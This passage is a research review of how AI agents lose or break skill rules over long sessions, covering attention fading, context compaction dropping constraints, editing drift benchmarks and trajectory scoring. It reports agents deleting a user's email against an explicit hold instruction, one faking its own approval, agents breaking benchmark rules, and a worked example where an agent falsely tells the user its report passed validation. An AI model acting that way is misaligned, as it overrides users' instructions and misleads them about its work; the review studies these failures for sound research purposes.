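The experiment measured when agents opened the skill's files and whether the agents passed, but not whether they followed particular rules. The results are compatible with a recently read rule having more influence, but the experiment did not test this.

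### Why a rule in context might lose its effect

Gamage favours an explanation based on attention, the operation by which a language model gives each earlier token a weight when it produces the next one. As the context grows, the model spreads this weight over more text, so the rule may receive less of it. This idea builds on the 2023 "lost in the middle" finding that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the start or end of the context. McMillan cites newer work, including a 2025 Chroma Research report in which 18 models performed worse as their input grew. Most of that research tests whether a model can find a fact when asked a question. A standing rule is different because the model has to apply it even when nothing in the later text prompts it to.

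Neither study of fading measured attention directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Gamage's regression found that the number of tokens in the context predicted failure, while the number of turns added nothing detectable. Qwen's results also fit, since adding 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions cut its compliance with the bullet rule at turn 5 from 60% to 10%. But Mistral's results don't fit well:

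| Mistral summaries without bullet points | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging tools only | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| With 20 cloud tools added | 50% | 53% | 37% | 43% | 33% | 20% |

After turn 5, compliance kept falling in both arms, but the extra text did not visibly lower it further. If the amount of text were the main cause, compliance should have stayed lower in the arm with more text. The amount of text also does not easily explain the early misses in McMillan's sessions, because an agent that has written three functions has usually not filled much of its context.

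Recent material, such as tool output about the current problem, may also compete with the rule because of its content. None of these experiments varied tool output, but the comparison of neutral tool descriptions with cloud tools comes close to testing this. In Llama 3.3 70B, the neutral descriptions didn't raise the failure rate, while the cloud tools raised it from about 19% to 27%. Gamage concludes that content accounts for the entire effect in Llama and 62% of it in Gemini 2.5 Flash. With roughly 180 trials per arm, however, chance would produce a gap as large as Llama's about one time in ten. A trial also counted as a failure if the model broke any of the eight rules, so the results can't show which rules were affected. In the audit experiment, pass rates were equal with relevant and irrelevant text, which doesn't support an effect of content either, but that comparison was small.

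An agent may also imitate its own earlier responses. Once a conversation contains a bulleted list, the model has an example of bullets to follow as well as a rule against them. The same tendency would help it keep including an incident number that appears in all its previous responses. Nemotron's results suggest that each compliant response made the next more likely. Without the added tools, it included the incident number in 37% of summaries at turn 5 and in all of them at turn 25. Gamage accepts that imitation may sustain the required elements but argues that it can't be the whole explanation, because compliance would then have been high from the start. That objection is weak, because the effect of imitation would take time to build up.

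The coding experiment gives mixed evidence on whether agents imitate code that lacks the required comment. Compliance was lowest in the sidebar refactor, where many existing functions lacked the comment. That fits imitation, but the refactor differed from the other tasks in many other ways. Agents also still added the comment more than half the time after their first miss, so any imitation was inconsistent.

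Compliance could decline because the work changes, even if the rule's influence does not. This probably explains some of the coding results, since compliance varied so much between tasks and kinds of file. It is a less plausible explanation for the debugging trials, where the user made the same request at every depth. Even there, the model may have more to report after 25 turns, and a longer summary has more places where it could use a bullet point.

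One experiment could separate most of these explanations. A researcher would save a conversation at turn 16 and make four copies. They would rewrite the model's earlier responses without bullet points in the first copy, shorten the tool descriptions in the second, restate the rule in the third, and leave the fourth unchanged. They would then send the same final request to each copy many times. If imitation is the main cause, the first copy should do best. If the volume of text matters most, shortening the tool descriptions should help more than removing the bullet points. Gamage proposes a version of the bullet-point comparison as future work.

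### Prohibitions that fade and are still broken less often

On the Skill-Use benchmark, agents kept prohibitions better than they carried out required steps. This can be consistent with Gamage's claim that prohibitions decay and requirements persist, despite the apparent contradiction, because the benchmark measured average compliance, while Gamage measured how compliance changed with conversation length.

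Suppose that agents in the payments audit obey the ban on changing source files in 99% of short runs and 90% of long ones, and re-run the validation script in 70% of runs of either length. The ban is the only rule they follow less often in long runs, but even there they follow it more often than they re-run the script.

Both patterns appear in Gamage's data. The table below averages the published rates from the arm without added tools, weighting each rule equally.

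| Model | Required elements, turn 5 | Required elements, turn 25 | Prohibitions, turn 5 | Prohibitions, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 71% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 82% | 78% | 92% | 79% |
| Nemotron 120B | 46% | 96% | 95% | 91% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Qwen's compliance with prohibitions fell by 13 points but still ended slightly above its compliance with required elements. Averaged over all six depths, Qwen complied with 85% of prohibitions and 79% of required elements, and Nemotron with 91% and 84%. The paper reports a statistically significant tendency for prohibitions to fail more often in both models. These averages show the opposite, so the reported result must depend on how the test counts failures.

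A high average for prohibitions is unsurprising, because an agent that does nothing obeys all of them and misses every required step. Many prohibitions also ban things the agent had little reason to do. For example, few models would use the word "however" in an incident summary even without a rule against it, but none would come up with the incident number without being told it.

The claim that requirements persist is the weaker half of Gamage's conclusion. Like the incident number, the "// @tracked" comment is a short string that the agent must add every time, yet compliance with it fell as the session went on. The required elements that did persist also appeared in each response, which gave the model a recent example to copy. A step such as re-running validation after the last edit comes only once, at the end of the job, so the agent may have no earlier example of its own to copy.

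## Rules deleted when the context is summarised

In the experiments on fading, the rule was probably still in the model's context when the agent broke it. Compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, can remove the rule entirely. Three studies from 2026 found that summaries often kept the task but dropped rules about how to do it. How often this happened depended heavily on which model wrote the summary and on the kind of rule.

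### From a full window to a summary

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the process in Codex, whose code is public. Codex has a token threshold for each model, set below the size of the context window so that the whole conversation still fits when compaction starts. When a session crosses the threshold, Codex sends the model the entire history with a fixed prompt asking for a summary, which replaces the history. From then on, the model receives its standing system instructions, the summary and anything added to the conversation afterwards.

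Gemini CLI works similarly. Claude Code first uses steps that take less computation, such as shortening large tool outputs, and OpenCode can also clear the results of old tool calls. Other software keeps only the most recent messages, without writing a summary.

The full transcript usually stays in storage, but the harness doesn't send it to the model again. The harness could write a new summary from the transcript before every call, but this would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Agents therefore reuse the existing summary, and the next compaction works from that summary plus the newer messages. A rule missing from the first summary will also be missing from the second unless something restores it in between.

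The model also has to write the summary before it knows what later steps will require. Suppose the context window fills up when the agent auditing the payments module has read 25 of its 40 files. A sensible summary would list the files it has read, the findings so far and the 15 files left. It could easily omit the requirement to re-run the validation script after the last edit, because the agent hasn't needed it yet.

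A rule that has faded can still affect the agent's next action. McMillan's agents, for example, often added the required comment even after the first time they missed it. A deleted rule has no direct effect until the agent reads it again or somebody repeats it, though the agent may still comply by habit or by copying its earlier work. If every finding in the half-written report cites a line, the next one probably will too, but the ban on changing source files leaves no such pattern to copy.

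### Violations with and without compaction

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. Seven models each ran nine tasks three times. With the full history in context, agents broke the rule in none of the 189 episodes. After the history was summarised once, they broke it in 30% of episodes. Agents that had never received the rule took the prohibited action in 47% of episodes.

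The violation rate after compaction was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company policies that a model would have no reason to guess, but by only six for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. Most rules in an audit skill are of the first kind. However, Chen gave the summaries a tight word limit, so the 30% does not estimate the rate for a harness on its default settings.

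A follow-up with GLM-5.1 tested whether the missing rule caused the violations. The model never broke the rule when it had the full 5,900-token history. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. This is strong evidence that deletion alone can cause violations. The test provides little evidence about fading, because 5,900 tokens is a short history for an agent.

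The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule came from. In a comparison with three models and five tasks, compaction did not raise violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness keeps. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. Tool output is the closest of these to a skill, because an agent that opens SKILL.md with a tool call receives the text as tool output.

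*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more lifelike test, modelled on a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's email. The user asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then sent a message such as "Keep going." The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted email in 30 of 100 sessions.

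The agent deleted email in two of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 where it had not. The researchers made only 20 summaries and continued each one with five different messages, so the sample is effectively smaller than 100 sessions. They also ran no equally long sessions without compaction for comparison.

Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval, then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool. So restoring a deleted rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

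### How often summaries keep a rule

The inbox instruction is what Wang and colleagues call a side constraint, a requirement or preference from the user that governs how the system carries out a task and still applies to later responses or actions. Removing it leaves the main goal intact but changes which behaviour is acceptable. For example, a user's goal might be to let Sarah know by email that they are running late. If the user also asks the agent to show them a draft of this and every later message before sending it, that request is a side constraint.

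The researchers wrote 15 such constraints and inserted each into 50 long histories in each of three scenarios (chat, tool use and research), which gave 750 instances per scenario for each compaction method. Chat histories joined an average of 128 short conversations, tool-use histories joined about seven agent trajectories, and each research history was a single long run of searching and reading. Histories were about 100,000 tokens long, with the constraint in the first user message. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each compacted context still contained the constraint. A person checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them.

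The table shows the share of constraints that remained after the context was shortened. One method kept only the last five turns, and another, LLMLingua-2, deleted individual tokens. The others had a language model write a summary, using either Anthropic's general summary prompt or the prompt from Pi, which has a section for constraints and preferences. The GPT-5.4-mini results come from a separate test on histories of 220,000 tokens, with 300 instances per scenario.

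| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
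| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The study reports an average retention of 17%, which matches the plain average of the 24 figures in the table. This average is a poor guide to what any particular harness would retain. The first six rows average about 6%, while the two rows for GPT-5.4-mini average about 50%. Two of the first six methods also had almost no chance of keeping a constraint from the first message.

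Summaries of longer histories lost more rules. In the tool-use scenario, rule retention reached about 90% with 10,000-token histories. The summaries hardly grew with the history. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 631 for a 100,000-token one, so it compressed the longer history much more heavily.

A constraint's position also affected retention, unlike in McMillan's configuration files. For the same model and prompt, retention was 36% for a constraint in the first user message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message before compaction. This puts skills at a disadvantage, because an agent usually opens them near the start of a job. Firmer wording helped somewhat. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1% of plainly worded constraints in the tool-use scenario and 22.0% of those that began with "This is an important constraint:".

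Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, along with the trajectories of coding agents that worked on those issues. No method of shortening the context kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns still preserved 17.5%, because some agents had repeated the constraint while working.

Losing these constraints did less harm than expected from the retention figures, because the model would often have done what they required anyway. After each compaction, the researchers asked a model to choose between a compliant and a non-compliant action. It chose the compliant one 80% to 86% of the time, and 93% to 98% of the time when they added the constraint after the summary.

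### Keeping the rules in a separate record

In the study's remedy, the harness stores constraints in a list outside the conversation, so preserving them doesn't depend on the summary. After each user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks for instructions meant to last beyond the current request and adds each new one to the list as a single sentence. At compaction, the harness adds the list after the summary. Neither the main model nor the summary prompt has to change.

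| Scenario | Retained in summary | Retained in separate list | Compliance with summary alone | Compliance with list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

These are averages over the six methods tested on the shorter histories. A model guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, so compliance with the summary alone was barely better than chance. Telling the model in the summary prompt to preserve every lasting constraint helped much less than the list did. In the chat scenario, this instruction raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

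The list keeps the rules from being deleted and also puts them at the end of a short context, just before the next request. This placement makes a large difference. The next table shows how often three models chose the compliant answer in the tool-use scenario. Gpt-oss-120b wrote all the summaries, using Anthropic's prompt.

| Model choosing the answer | No rule | Full history with rule at the start | Summary of that history | Summary with rule added at the end |
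|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.1% | 65.1% | 58.5% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 44.5% | 45.7% | 59.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 37.9% | 39.3% | 45.8% | 99.4% |

For Qwen3 and Gemma-4, a rule at the start of 100,000 tokens had almost no effect, even though it was still in the context. Both models did better with the summary, although only 18.5% of summaries contained the rule. Compaction can therefore delete a rule, but it can also make a surviving rule more effective by removing the text around it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain in the last column comes from the shorter context and how much from the rule's position.

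The high retention figures also don't account for instructions that were wrongly kept. They measure how often the list contained the intended constraint, so a list that also contained several instructions meant for a single request would score just as well.

The extractor as tested would probably miss most of the instructions in a skill. It takes constraints only from the user's messages, but the agent often receives SKILL.md as tool output. Its prompt also excludes instructions that apply only to the current task, as many steps in an audit procedure do. A harness could copy the requirements from SKILL.md into the list when the agent opens the file, but the study did not test this.

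### Task scores that hold while rules disappear

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on jobs that can take hours. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in OpenCode on three benchmarks. In PaperBench, an agent has to replicate machine-learning papers. In ProgramBench, it has to rebuild a program from a copy that it can run but not read, and in PostTrainBench, it has to train a small language model further. The researchers used a few tasks from each benchmark and ran each task twice in every setting.

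The researchers triggered compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each scored similarly at every threshold. On PaperBench, GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent compaction, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. Gemini rarely filled its context enough to provide evidence, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion.

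Salle and colleagues argue that scores hold up because the goal is fixed and the agent's progress is on disk. After a compaction, the agent can reread its code and carry on. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the files.

ProgramBench also has three rules that appeared only in the first message: do not copy the original program into the submission, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every summary for each rule. On average, the first summary of a run was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth was missing 1.93 and the thirtieth was missing 2.65. The summary prompt had included a request for constraints that should persist. The true losses may be slightly higher, because when Sonnet 5 disagreed with a human reader, it had usually counted a missing rule as present.

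Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 also compacted less often, about five times per run at the lowest threshold, so few of its runs can have reached a tenth compaction. The average at that point therefore comes mostly from the two GPT models. Part of the rise from one missing rule to two probably occurred because fewer Opus 4.6 runs were being counted, rather than because individual runs lost more rules.

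The study doesn't show that losing these rules made agents cheat. In the runs where agents broke the rules, they had started doing so before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule might instead lead an agent to leave it out of the summary, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it.

Losses were smaller in real sessions. In 44 recorded Claude Code sessions with at least one compaction, the researchers identified 269 constraints that users had set beforehand. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It dropped only 6.2% of the constraints that described a feature to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what to change. In an audit skill, "open every file in scope" is an instruction about how to work, and "change no source file" is a limit on what to change.

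The 81% isn't directly comparable with the 28.6% ceiling for constraints from GitHub issues, because the two studies counted different things. More than a third of the Claude Code constraints described features, which a summary of the work tends to include anyway. Salle and colleagues also counted a constraint as kept if the summary clearly implied it, while Wang and colleagues required it to appear as an instruction. The studies also used different models to write the summaries.

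### Reopening SKILL.md after compaction

The ProgramBench rules were only in the conversation, but a skill is also a file on disk, so after a compaction the agent can reopen SKILL.md and recover every requirement exactly. But it has to know that a skill applies and that it no longer has the full text. A summary such as "auditing the payments module, 25 of 40 files done" includes neither fact. A better summary would add "following the audit skill; reread SKILL.md before writing the report".

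One method that Salle and colleagues tried comes close to testing this. Before each compaction, the harness saved the entire history to a file, and the summary included the file's location. PaperBench scores stayed near the baseline for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The researchers reported task scores for this method, but not whether agents recovered lost rules. A saved history is also much harder to use than a skill, because the agent has to search hundreds of thousands of tokens for a few sentences.

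Some harnesses reload instructions automatically. As of May 2026, Anthropic's documentation stated that after compaction, Claude Code puts back the text of skills the agent has used. It shortens long skills, keeping the start of each file, and drops the least recently used skills if the total is too large. Anthropic therefore advises authors to put the most important instructions near the top. A final checklist is usually at the bottom, so it is cut first when a skill is shortened.

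Supporting files have less protection. Claude Code also rereads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. If the payments skill keeps its list of report fields in a separate document, recently changed source files and drafts will tend to take those places. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does not restore the list of skill descriptions after a manual compaction, so the agent could be unaware of skills on disk that it hasn't opened yet, such as a release skill needed only at the end of the job.

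None of the three studies put its rules in a SKILL.md file that the agent could reopen, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. How often agents reread a skill after compaction is therefore unknown. This would be fairly easy to measure from trajectories, but it would be harder to distinguish agents that reread the skill because the summary mentioned it from those that received it again automatically.

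## Simulated chains of edits and the drift they produce

Editing drift, one of the audit study's classes of failure, can occur even when the agent has every requirement in its context. Two 2026 benchmarks deliberately create the conditions for it. In DELEGATE-52, models edit a document 20 times in a row, and in SWE-Shift, a software project changes while an agent is working on it.

### Four edits to one report

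Suppose the agent has finished its report on the payments module. All eleven findings have a line number and a full set of fields, and the validation script passes. The user then asks the agent to sort the findings by severity, and the agent makes four more edits.

| Edit | Findings with a line number | Empty fields | Validation script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewrite the whole file in the new order | 10 of 11 | 0 | Fails |
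| 2. Write finding nine again to restore its line number | 11 of 11 | 1 | Fails |
| 3. Fill in the empty field | 11 of 11 | 0 | Passes |
| 4. Shorten finding two | 10 of 11 | 0 | Not run |

In the first edit, the agent had to reproduce text that nobody had asked it to change, and it left out a line number. In the second edit, it restored the line number but dropped the severity rating. In the fourth edit, it cut a sentence that happened to contain the line number for finding two. It then told the user that the report had passed validation, which was true only of the version before that edit.

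Rewriting a whole file can damage any part of it, whereas a command that replaces one passage leaves the rest untouched. If each of the report's 11 findings has five fields, the report has 55 fields. A model that copies each field correctly 99.9% of the time has about a 5% chance of damaging at least one field in a single rewrite, and a 42% chance over ten rewrites.

Repairs involve less text, but the agent may focus on the reported defect and overlook the other requirements for the same passage. The complaint that prompts a repair can also be wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies how agents damage correct work after a false accusation. In one task, the agent must write a short to-do list before acting on a complaint about a firewall, and decide whether to include the unsupported allegation.

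### Measuring damage without a correct answer

Drift over many edits is hard to measure because somebody would normally have to write the correct document for every step. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided this by using edits that a second instruction can reverse. In one example, the model splits a charity's accounting ledger into separate files by expense type. It then receives those files with an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so the original serves as the answer key.

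The DELEGATE-52 benchmark covers 52 kinds of document, including recipes, subtitles, music notation and Python code. It has 310 real documents, most of them between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens long, with five to ten reversible edits for each. The main experiment tested 19 models on chains of ten round trips, each an edit followed by its reversal, for 20 edits in total.

For each kind of document, a program extracts the contents and compares them with the original. Ingredients make up 40% of a recipe's score, steps 40% and tips 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong.

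Each edit ran in a new session with only the current files and one instruction. The sessions had no long history, so the losses can't come from fading or compaction.

The method can't separate damage done by the original edit from damage done by its reversal, and people seldom ask for such reversals in ordinary work. A model can also score too well by doing only part of an edit, which leaves less to undo. GPT-5.4 reviewed 12,409 individual edits and judged that the model had attempted only part of the instruction in about one in six. The published scores may therefore somewhat overstate how well models carry out full edits.

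### Results after 20 edits

The three best models lost an average of 25% of document content, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. The table shows the scores of six models and the share of runs in which a single round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a drop of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
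| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

Scores after a few edits may not predict scores after many. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20. When Laban and colleagues extended the chain to 100 edits for a few models, scores kept falling, though more slowly, and GPT-5.4 ended below 60%.

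These models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer models appear to have no published results. Newer models would probably do better, given that only 16 months separate GPT-4o from GPT-5.4.

Models often reproduced a document almost perfectly for several rounds and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one, rather than losing a little each round through many small mistakes, as the copying arithmetic for the payments report would predict. Drops of at least 10 points account for more than 80% of the total loss, which is why the paper calls the errors "sparse but severe". For GPT-5.4, 45% of runs had no such drop. In the other 55%, these drops totaled about 48 points per run on average. The 25% average therefore combines many documents that had fairly little damage with others that had serious damage.

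Stronger models also cause a different kind of damage. Among the weakest models, around 70% of the loss came from missing items, such as an ingredient or a ledger entry. For the two Claude models, missing items accounted for about a quarter of the loss, and most of it came from items that were present but wrong. This matters for how a skill's author words a check, because a test that every finding has a line number will still pass if an edit changes "line 212" to "line 121".

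### Kinds of document, length and distractors

Python was the only kind of document for which most models (17 of 19) scored at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level for 11 of the 52 kinds. In a separate test of single round trips with GPT-5.2, scores averaged 97% for science and engineering files and 90% for everyday documents such as recipes. Documents with repetitive structure scored higher than ordinary prose. An audit report contains both repetitive structure and prose, so good results on code may not carry over to the report about that code.

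GPT-5.2 did worst on edits that reorganized the whole document, such as splitting, merging and classifying, and better on local changes to text. On a subset of the documents, GPT-5.4 scored 87% when it repeated the same round trip ten times but 67% when it rotated among different ones.

Further experiments with GPT-5.4 changed the conditions. The tests of document length used five kinds of document and no unrelated files.

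| Condition | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Without distractor files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| With tools | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| 1,000-token documents | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 4,000-token documents | 94.1% | 79.0% |
| 10,000-token documents | 90.1% | 59.9% |

The distractors were documents on a related subject that the model didn't need, totalling 8,000 to 12,000 tokens. Removing them barely changed GPT-5.4's score after two edits but raised it by six points after 20. The gain after 20 edits was three to eight points for the other three models in this comparison. Document length had a larger effect, and the gap between short and long documents also widened with each round. An agent that keeps all eleven findings in one long file therefore takes a greater risk with each rewrite than one with a separate file for each finding.

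### The dispute over tools

All four models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools did worse than without them, by an average of six points after 20 edits, even though an agent with tools can change a single line without regenerating the file.

The software developer Simon Willison objected to this comparison in the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. The experiment's harness let a model read a file, write a whole file or run Python, but it had no command for replacing one passage. A model that rewrote the file itself, instead of using Python to edit it, therefore ran the same risk as a model without tools. Willison argued that the result had more to do with the harness than with the models, and that an experienced engineer could improve it.

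The paper's data partly support his argument. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 used Python for about 40% of their edits and lost only about three points compared with working without tools, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 used it for 15% or less and lost eight or nine. This is only suggestive, because there are just four models and they differ in ability. Edits made by a program can also do unintended damage. Another commenter described a model that was asked to update the comment at the top of each source file and wrote a script that also changed every line ending.

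Microsoft Research's follow-up post, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), agreed that the study's simplified harness doesn't represent production systems. It described the benchmark as a stress test and said that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialized tools. Neither the post nor Willison gave new measurements, so the size of that reduction is unknown. Despite the criticism, the main result still holds for models that rewrite whole files, but it probably overstates the damage from an agent that makes mostly small, targeted edits.

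### Changing the project while the agent works

Some drift occurs because the agent removes something that became necessary after it started. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 scenarios based on real software repositories. In each scenario, the agent starts an ordinary coding task, and the harness saves the agent's history and files partway through. The harness then runs two continuations from that point, a "Clean" one in which nothing changes and a "Shifted" one in which something relevant does, such as a colleague editing the code, the goal being revised or a source of information going out of date.

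There are twelve kinds of change, with ten scenarios for each and nine possible moments for the change to occur. That gives 1,080 pairs of continuations for each of 17 agent systems. A continuation succeeds only if it passes every applicable check, including checks that the agent preserved other people's valid work.

All 17 systems did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of Clean continuations and 25% of Shifted ones, while Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 62% and 18%, respectively. Astra also succeeded with the change in 30% of the cases where it succeeded without it.

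The gap reflects more than drift, because shifted continuations have extra checks, such as whether the agent looked at the new state before editing. Some of the preservation checks are also strict. In one scikit-learn case, GPT-5.6 Sol made the requested change correctly but failed partly because it had also edited a test file.

Huang and colleagues published detailed records for 24 scenarios, all run with GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex app. The model passed 11 of the Clean continuations and 4 of the Shifted ones.

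One of its failures was in Django, a framework for building websites. Django stores changes to a database as a list of operations, and the task was to cancel out pairs in which one operation adds an index and another removes it. While the agent was working, a collaborator added a method that controls when operations may be combined, which other code could also use. The agent first called this method in its solution, but a few steps later it deleted the method and compared the names of the operations directly. The solution passed all 39 of the original tests but failed the preservation check because the collaborator's method was gone. When the agent started from the same saved point without the collaborator's change, it passed.

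A similar failure involved Fluentd, a program that collects logs. A reviewer asked for quieter error messages when a connection closes during shutdown, while keeping the existing handling of failed deliveries. The agent added the quieter messages, but it also returned an empty result when information about a delivery was missing, when it should have still treated that delivery as failed. This resembles the repair to finding nine, where an edit made for one requirement broke another that applied to the same passage.

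Agents sometimes kept other people's work. While repairing the networking library gRPC, the same model built on a collaborator's error-reporting policy and passed every check. In 57% of the scenarios where a collaborator changed something the agent's code indirectly depended on, Astra either succeeded in both continuations or finished before the change.

### Results that go out of date

A change elsewhere can make earlier information unreliable even when the agent's own files stay the same. Huang and colleagues included ten scenarios in which the agent's evidence was out of date. To pass, the agent had to get current evidence before editing the code or accepting it as finished.

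In one of these, the task was to add the joblib package to the scikit-learn library's version report. GPT-5.6 Sol detected that its source of task evidence was stale and switched it back to the current version, but then edited the code without fetching anything from the restored source. The code was correct, but the run failed because the model hadn't gathered the required fresh evidence and had made an edit outside the permitted scope.

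This is weaker evidence about out-of-date validation than it might seem, because the agent ran the available tests after its edit and the step it skipped was a required lookup. It had also failed the Clean continuation of the same scenario.

None of the 17 systems earned any paired success on the stale-evidence scenarios, but these zeros don't show that stale evidence alone makes every agent fail. Paired success normally requires passing both continuations, so a system can also score zero because it fails the underlying task. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed the Clean continuation in both published stale-evidence cases.

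Another experiment, with five systems, suggests that old information in the conversation can hurt an agent's performance. The researchers first told the agent that something had changed, then also let it read the current state, and finally also removed the conversation from before the change. Together, these steps raised paired success by six to nine percentage points, though the best system still reached only 17.5%. Removing the old conversation gave the largest gain in four of the five systems.

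### Drift in ordinary work and the last edit

The two benchmarks show that damage can accumulate over repeated edits, and that an agent can remove valid work while the original tests still pass. They don't measure how often agents meet a skill's requirements and later undo them in ordinary use. Laban and colleagues chose a long chain of demanding edits, Huang and colleagues inserted a change into every Shifted continuation, and neither group tested agents with a skill loaded.

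To measure the rate, a researcher would have to save every version of the output, run the validation script on each, and count the requirements that one version met and a later one missed.

Someone using a skill has to decide which checks to repeat after a later edit. Correcting a spelling mistake in the report can't change whether the source files are intact, for example, but rewriting the report could affect every finding in it. Unless the skill's author can say which edits are harmless, the simplest rule is to repeat every check that depends on the edited file. A harness could enforce this by storing a digital fingerprint of the report when validation passes and blocking delivery if the fingerprint later changes.

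The rule also applies to repairs. If the final check finds a missing line number and the agent adds it, that addition is another edit and needs its own check. The work should end with a check that passes, because a fix may cause a new defect.

Even a check after the last edit can miss drift if it covers only the final version. If a rewrite drops finding seven, the ten remaining findings may still have line numbers and complete fields, and therefore pass the script. Comparing the report with the last validated version would reveal the missing finding and any severity rating changed from "high" to "low".

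A program that lists the exact differences helps with that comparison. When Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how well pairs of original and reconstructed documents matched, its ratings correlated only moderately with their specialized scores (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement). For documents of similar length, the correlation fell to 0.47. Model judges also tended to rate damaged documents too highly, so a model asked in general terms whether two versions match could miss the small but serious errors that the stronger models make.

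## Scoring and classifying failures from recorded trajectories

The editing benchmarks grade the files a model leaves behind, but trajectories also show what the agent did along the way. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used trajectories to score how closely agents follow real skills. Four other studies from 2026 used them to sort runs by what went wrong or what the skill changed, and three of the four labelled the runs with a language model or fixed rules.

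### How the Skill-Use benchmark scores a run

The Skill-Use benchmark pairs 79 skills, chosen from public repositories and two earlier benchmarks, with 177 tasks. As in ordinary use, the agent has to open the skill's full text itself. The researchers then check the trajectory and the finished files against a rubric that the agent never sees. The rubrics contain 1,314 items, an average of 7.4 each. The skill-use score excludes items that only establish whether a run can be scored and items that record whether the agent produced what the user requested.

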